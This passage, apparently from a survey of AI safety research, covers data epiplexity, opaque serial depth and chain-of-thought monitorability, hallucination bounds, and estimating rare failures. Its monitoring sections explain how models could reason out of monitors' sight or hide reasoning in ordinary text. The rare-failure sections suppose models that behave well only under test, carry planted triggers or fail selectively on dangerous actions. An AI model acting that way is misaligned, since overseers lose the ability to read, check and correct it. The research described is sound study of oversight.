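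For larger datasets, they combined the simpler estimate with fitted scaling laws. If the data term of the loss is (D₀/D)^β, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches

(β/(1 − β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

as the compute budget grows. Their constants give the following limits for a trillion tokens.

| Data | Epiplexity in the limit |
|---|---|
| Text | 11 gigabytes |
| Images as 32×32 grids of learned codes | 1.7 gigabytes |
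| Video as learned codes | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Images as 32×32 grids of pixels | 0.6 gigabytes |

Even for text, this is only about 3% of the total information. The text figure uses the original Chinchilla fit; the corrected fit lowers it to 8.8 gigabytes but does not change the ranking. The two image figures show how much the encoding matters, although a trillion tokens do not cover the same images under both encodings.

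The paper's evidence about choosing training text comes from Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method that favours the parts of a dataset on which the loss is falling fastest. Models with 1.3 billion parameters did better on seven tasks when ADO chose their 125 billion training tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and their training data also had a higher estimated epiplexity. But *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) found that training only on the Pile's largest part, ordinary web text, worked even better than ADO. Differences between selection methods on the Pile may therefore come mostly from how much web text each method picks.

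Su and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, tested the link to transfer more directly. They trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks. Because there are only five data points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0 to 0.99. They also built EpiSelect, a data selection method that aims for high epiplexity, and tested it on a more balanced collection.

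| Average accuracy on ten tasks | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gain over ADO is negligible for the small model and half a percentage point for the large one, with three training runs per method. In a second experiment, a text generator was rewarded for producing data that raised a learner's epiplexity. Training on this text improved the learner's average score on a set of language tasks more than training on text from the unmodified generator did.

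Finzi and colleagues stress that data can contain a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a formula that stands in for epiplexity when training image encoders. They proved that two encodings of the same images can get the same score even if one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. The theorem is about the formula, but epiplexity has the same weakness because it also measures only the amount of structure.

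## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

In the cellular-automaton experiments on epiplexity, the best transformers at large budgets wrote out 16 intermediate rows before the final one. Anyone could follow the calculation by reading those rows, whereas a transformer that computes the final row directly leaves no intermediate steps to read. Written reasoning also helps people oversee language models, because a person or a second model can read a chain of thought and check it for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

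### Why long reasoning should appear in the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for reading models' chains of thought, partly on the basis of the transformer's architecture. Because only written tokens link one forward pass to the next, a calculation with more successive steps than one pass can hold must go through the text. If a harmful plan needs that many steps, some of the planning must go through the text, where a monitor may catch it.

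The argument doesn't cover harmful actions that take only a quick decision. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, expect many of the most worrying tasks to need long serial reasoning, because a planner has to develop a strategy and then keep revising it. A standard planning problem cited in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. A computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot. This is a worst-case result, so a real scheme could still be an easy case.

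The TC0 limit on a single pass applies only as inputs grow without bound, so we can learn little from it about a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a number that anyone can estimate for a specific model if they know its architecture.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth by treating the network as a circuit of very simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a gigantic lookup table could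 compute the same function. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what counts as a layer, and an attention layer involves more successive operations than a plain matrix multiplication.

The next step is to mark the circuit nodes that people can interpret, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked node to another that doesn't pass through any other marked node.

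A network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output has a total depth of 9 steps. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which takes 4 steps. The output needs the same multiplication and addition but no ReLU, which takes 3 steps.

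Suppose this network runs 1,000 times, with each output fed back in as the next input. If every output is a readable word, the opaque serial depth is still 9, because each path stops at the next word. If the outputs are numbers that nobody can interpret, the path continues through all 1,000 runs and the depth is 9,000, even though the amount of computation is the same.

A standard transformer with a chain of thought works like the first version. COCONUT, a design from Meta, works like the second. It feeds the last layer's hidden state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This is called a latent chain of thought.

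### Bounds for the Gemma models

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore counted the steps in the natural circuit by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, treating the input and output tokens as readable.

| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
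|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Much of the depth comes from long sums. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and a layer of the smallest model does several such sums one after another. In that model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and each reach a depth of 181 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the model's total depth. If the same model reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states, the bound on its depth would be about 4.5 million.

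The hand calculations take hours, so the researchers also released a program that does them in seconds. Its bounds for these models are 27% to 29% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

They used the program to study a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feedforward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. It had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active for any one token. Its bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token. Experts run in parallel, so adding more of them increases a model's capacity without lengthening its longest path. However, about two thirds of the gap comes from the number of layers, which was 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in Gemma.

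However, a mixture of experts does not guarantee a low figure. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on the newer Gemma 4 family. The upper bound was 21,235 for the 26B A4B model, which is a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the dense 31B model. Because these are upper bounds, the difference may only mean that the program found a less efficient circuit for the first model.

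### How other designs compare

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how the depth grows for other architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in each hidden state and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The example uses L = 50, T = 100,000, D = 4,096 and K = 10,000, and ignores constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Example |
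|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent layers instead of attention | O((L + T) log D) | 1.2 million |
| Latent chain of thought | O(L·K·(log T + log D)) | 14.5 million |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D | – |

A recurrent layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. With a memory, the length of the text and the number of layers don't limit the path, because the model can read an entry, process it further and write it back any number of times.

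Some recurrent designs are shallower than this suggests, because the measure depends on the function a model computes, not on how engineers run it. Mamba, for instance, usually passes a hidden state from token to token. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the same function can be computed in parallel with logarithmic overhead, so Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

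Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly. If people can read the block after every revision, the opaque serial depth is that of a single revision.

### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times deeper, or 1.1 times

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a test of that condition because it passes both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. The vector for each position is an average of the embeddings of all possible tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), weighted by their predicted probabilities. Engels and colleagues computed the depth with and without assuming that people can interpret these vectors.

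| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between revisions | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only tokens that the model gave a probability above 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed about the same. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the first revisions, matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. So the vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about the wording. The model can do without the rest of the information,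 but it may still use it when it is available.

Readable snapshots may also fail to explain how the model got from one to the next. In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it, so the finished text lacked a number the calculation had depended on.

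On existing tests of monitorability, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. But its answers in these tests spanned several 256-token blocks, which the model writes in order, much like an ordinary language model. Monitoring may work less well for reasoning that fits inside one block.

### NLS depth: a definition that developers can apply before training

DiffusionGemma counts as either 28.6 or 1.1 times deeper, depending on a judgement about readability that the researchers could make only after training and testing the model. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a figure that developers could calculate from their plans for a model. In work first published in September 2026, they proposed NLS depth ("natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth), which changes three parts of the definition.

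| Part of the definition | Original measure | NLS depth | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable nodes | A judgement based on tests or training incentives | Nodes that meet fixed rules about their origin | Developers can apply the rules before training |
| Gates | A restricted list of operations | Any function of two 32-bit values | Fixed precision makes constant factors meaningful, and the rule is simpler |
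| Size of the circuit | Polynomial in the number of parameters | At most 10²⁶ gates | "Polynomial" has no clear meaning for a single model |

Under the new rules, a node counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there during pretraining. Later changes must not add new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or mixtures of tokens, or make the existing tokens encode some other kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the node, because this could turn its output into whatever numbers most help the next step.

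The new gates lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, because a single gate can now do several operations at once and a 32-bit value can hold two of the model's 16-bit numbers. The model itself is unchanged, so figures are comparable only if they use the same definition and people put similar effort into finding shortcuts. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

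For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d values and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the width adds four steps per layer and doubling the text adds one, so the number of layers matters most. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla law recommends, depth grows only as the eighth root of compute. At the historical rate of five times more compute per year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

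No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. A latent chain of 1,000 steps would give even Gemma 3 1B a depth of nearly 2 million. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, lie between these extremes. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, but a developer could also run them 20 times.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high NLS depth partly because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain any dangerous reasoning. The definition's fixed rules count these steps anyway, which Sheffield and colleagues call a flaw.

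Sheffield and colleagues also classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its vectors are mixtures of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had argued that such mixtures generally remain interpretable, and experiments by Engels and colleagues support that for this model. Sheffield and colleagues reply that methods for decoding hidden states will probably work less well as models grow. Their rule seems the safer default when deciding whether to build a much larger model, but it probably overstates how opaque DiffusionGemma is today.

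### What a depth figure leaves open

Both measures set upper limits on what an architecture can compute, and a trained model may do much less. A model with a depth of a million may reach its answer after a few hundred steps. Training may also never find a computation that the network could represent, as with sparse parity. Low depth is only partly reassuring, because combining permutations in pairs composes a million of them in 20 rounds. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to plan a deception, so no depth is known to be safe.

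Depth also doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel. If many copies of a model exchanged hidden states, they could do far more unreadable computation than one copy, even at a similar depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also counting the total operations in any group of models whose exchanges don't pass through readable text.

The biggest problem for monitoring is that people may not be able to understand the text a model needs to write. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, at three levels of dependence on the written reasoning. In theory, text that looks ordinary can also carry information that readers can't detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed their chain of thought struggled to hide their reasoning from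 a monitor, but they expect that models trained to do so would eventually succeed.

One way to test whether a chain of thought carries hidden information is to paraphrase it and see whether the model still reaches the right answer. If it does, the model was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar wording can confuse a model even when the original wording carried no hidden information.

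Training can change how informative the text is without changing the depth. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to reason more briefly. Their chains became a worse guide to how they would answer related questions, but still mostly revealed when something planted in the prompt had influenced an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) used extra training to encourage chains to retain more information about the model's output. This substantially restored monitorability in models whose chains had become uninformative, and also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models without that problem.

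Hidden reasoning does not always defeat a monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. Detection depended more on the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words or in hidden states. The chains of hidden states were short, so the result is weak evidence about models that would reason this way for thousands of steps.

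### Models are solving more without visible reasoning

Direct tests show that models' unwritten reasoning has improved quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of their tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes.

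Greater depth may explain part of this jump. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times deeper than those models. Depth doesn't convert to minutes of human work at a fixed rate, so doubling it could in principle account for much or little of the improvement.

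OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. A model that predicts text better may have learned to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, and measuring its depth wouldn't reveal this improvement. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

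These results weaken the architectural argument without refuting it. A standard transformer still has to write out part of any sufficiently long serial computation, but fewer tasks now need one that long. Developers can use depth figures to spot the effect of a change such as latent reasoning before they train a model, and tests without written working to find which tasks a finished model can already do unseen. draganover wants every leading developer to publish such test results alongside its base models' perplexities. If developers published depth figures as well, outsiders could start to separate the effect of a deeper architecture from that of better pretraining.

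## Rare facts and rare failures: what a finite sample cannot settle

Any test of a trained model covers a limited number of inputs, and training data is limited too. Even trillions of tokens leave out the birthdays of most people who have ever lived. We can often estimate from a sample how much it has missed, even though we can't list everything that is missing.

### The share seen exactly once

Suppose a body of text mentions people's birthdays a million times, and 200,000 people's birthdays appear only once. The chance that the next mention concerns a new person is then about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of items seen exactly once by the sample size. It goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

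The estimate works if the mentions are independent draws from one source, because each of the million is then equally likely to have arrived last. The last mention is of someone new exactly when no other mention concerns the same person, which is true of 20% of the mentions. So 20% estimates the chance of seeing someone new after 999,999 mentions, and one more mention hardly changes that chance. It doesn't matter how common each person is. For n mentions, the error is around 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

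### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They assume that every statement in the training text is true and that the facts are arbitrary, so a learner cannot work out the missing ones from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, which a model can learn only from text that states it. A learner can infer the rules of arithmetic from examples, so the theorem does not apply to sums.

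The last condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text.

Suppose the training text lacks 20% of what real text states, weighted by how often it comes up. A calibrated model then has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability as a group. But it can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, the theorem states that with 99% probability

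hallucination rate ≥ (share seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

If half of all posts about someone's lunch describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of published articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have often invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

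The bound is useful only when falsehoods outnumber facts by a very wide margin. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday, which makes the third term 0.82. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing if the share seen once is 20%.

### Generating a statement and recognising a valid one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, closed this gap and extended the argument to errors of every kind. They compared writing valid statements with the yes-or-no task of recognising them. Half of the test statements for that task are valid ones drawn from real text, and half are random picks from a list of E possible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They proved that

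error rate in generation ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the total probability that the model and real text give to the accepted statements.

To prove this, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of the errors. Each of these has a model probability above 1/E, so the model generates one of them with probability at least a. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share r of real text. If δ is zero, the model's total probability for all rejected statements is r. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of this total, and rejected errors make up at least the remaining r − V/E. The model therefore generates errors at least a + r − V/E of the time. The misclassification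 rate is (a + r)/2, because the test is half valid statements and half errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would lower the training loss, so the model could not be at a minimum of the loss.

For arbitrary facts, the same approach gives a bound in terms of s, the share of N training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With 364 wrong answers per question, the error rate is at least

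s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

again with 99% probability. If s is 20% and δ is zero, a calibrated model trained on 100 million such examples gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of little more than s, so for large N the bound is close to the best possible.

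They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The general inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of thought, found the one D, so the error came from a weak model rather than missing data. More text also would not prevent errors when a model is asked to decrypt a message under a secure cipher.

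### A model can decline to answer

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. The theorems allow such a program because it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. They restrict base models, which have only learned to predict text. Later training can trade calibration for accuracy, and OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show calibration getting worse after reinforcement learning. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made this trade by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well, which reduced hallucination.

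Kalai and colleagues blame scoring rules for the guesses that remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

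This part of their argument is less secure than the theorems. It shows that guessing scores better than abstaining under the usual rules, but they did not show experimentally that changing the rules produces a model that abstains more. Developers also choose their own training rewards, and can penalise wrong answers however public benchmarks score them. Web search reduces errors by supplying missing facts, but the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. How often a finished assistant is wrong therefore depends largely on how its developer weighs wrong answers against unanswered questions.

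### What a clean test record allows

Tests can miss rare failures, just as training data can miss rare facts. If a model fails on a share p of its uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

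After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show which. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

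When testers do find failures, the Good–Turing estimate applies to them too. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests and find 40 kinds of failure, 30 of them only once. About 0.3% of later uses will produce a kind of failure that the testers have never seen, and fixing the 40 known kinds may not lower that rate.

### When someone chooses the failures

The 3/n rule assumes that real uses resemble the tests. But people who want harmful output look for inputs that produce it, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in a model can choose one so unlikely that random testing never includes it.

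Guarantees from learning theory have the same weakness. UK AISI's alignment team hopes to train honest systems through debate, a game designed so that honest answers win. The team notes that even if an open problem with such games is solved, the theory will usually guarantee a success rate of only 1 − ε. The standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur.

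Suppose ε is 0.0001 and a model takes a million actions, 100 of which could do serious harm if they went wrong. The guarantee permits 100 failures. If these are random, the expected number among the dangerous actions is 0.01. A model that failed selectively could fail on all 100 dangerous actions, 10,000 times the number expected from random failures, and still satisfy the guarantee.

Lowering ε helps only if the number of permitted failures drops below the number of dangerous opportunities. Another option is to limit what a single failure can do. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single output takes effect by itself. A question in AISI's learning-theory agenda is whether a system could apply training-like corrections to candidate actions before carrying one out. Both are still research problems.

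### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester with a limited number of runs can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. If an event has probability 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, a feasible sample almost always contains no examples of it, so sampling can't distinguish between these probabilities.

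A good method for estimating very small probabilities could even help with failures that someone causes by choosing the input. Suppose a distribution gives every possible input a probability of at least q. If the chance of a catastrophic output under that distribution is below q, then no input causes a catastrophic output. But for inputs of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, q can be at most about 10⁻⁹⁴. The definition of catastrophe must also be strict enough that a model never meets it by accident.

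The experiments used much less extreme numbers. Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight artificial sources of text, such as random Spanish tokens. The event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. To learn the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (4.3 billion) inputs for each model and source, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

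One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an output appears exactly when the input contains a one-in-a-million token, the tester can include that token half the time and count each hit as 0.000002. The average over all samples is then about one in a million, the true probability. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to favour.

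The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the list of numbers the model computes just before it outputs a token. The researchers split each list into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of artificial cases that produced the target token.

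Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation. Both beat a constant guess, which is effectively all that plain sampling could provide here. But importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of a chosen 256-bit hash is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but nobody can find an input that produces it, so the probability can be estimated only by reasoning about how the model works.

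The results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a new estimator that approaches the event in stages. An event with probability 10⁻⁸, for example, might become eight stages that each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The estimator searches over the model's internal numbers instead of text, which is easier but requires a guess about how those numbers are distributed.

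When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat the earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor may prefer. All these tests concern a single token from a small model, though. A developer could block a dangerous token, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

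### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues tested behaviours closer to real misuse. If a model refuses a dangerous request once, there may still be a small chance that it complies on another attempt. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. In many cases they could compute the probability of a specific harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

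They then forecast how the highest elicitation probability, p, grows with the number of queries, assuming that −log p falls as a power of that number. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries shrink the exponent by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice they fitted the curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

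The misuse tests concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the worst case among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

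The risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting the harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them elicits it is 63%.

These forecasts can estimate failure rates below 3/n because an elicitation probability carries more information than a pass or a fail. They still assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A new jailbreak technique would break both assumptions. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, while real deployments can be millions of times larger.

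### Calculating instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since made outperforming sampling its main goal. Its post *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

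The organisation's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network, that allows its average output to be estimated as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term the organisation has not fully defined. The main idea is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. If a network with yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on all 100 sampled inputs, a sampler estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose only explanation implies an average of 0 would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep estimating 0 for the rest. This caution is meant for models that behave well on every input a tester tries and badly elsewhere.

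The first published success concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with Gaussian inputs and calculate how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. Each unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly Gaussian. The method therefore tracks means, variances and correlations, plus a limited number of higher-order terms that describe departures from a Gaussian.

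For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs about n/ε², provided ε is at most of order 1/n and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center reports relative errors under 30% in some cases for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, using about as much computation as N samples. In practice, the code is often slower than sampling because the researchers have not optimised it for hardware.

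The networks people use are trained, however, and training creates the kind of structure that the method leaves out. The organisation hopes to record that structure as it forms and supply it to the estimator as advice. Looking for the structure only after training may not work, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. A scrambled network could hide a rare failure in the same way. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of the organisation's researchers, its researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice.

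## Robustness: the price in data, parameters and computation

Image classifiers that rarely fail on ordinary photographs often fail on copies with changes too small for people to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Random testing misses them because they can make up a negligible share of all inputs, even when almost every normal input has one close to it.

A classifier is robust at an input if it gives the correct label on every input within a small distance r. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error as the probability that a random test input has at least one misclassified neighbour within that distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual rule lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Testers cannot check every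 neighbour, so they search for misclassified ones. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper limits, which a better search could lower.

### Data: many weak clues

Schmidt and colleagues studied a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The i-th of the d numbers in an input is y·θ_i plus Gaussian noise, where the hidden values θ_i have a typical size of 1. The noise's standard deviation σ grows as d^(1/4), so each number is a very weak clue to the class.

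One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every θ_i is 1 or −1. For an input of class +1, the score w·x has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the error rate is below 0.1%.

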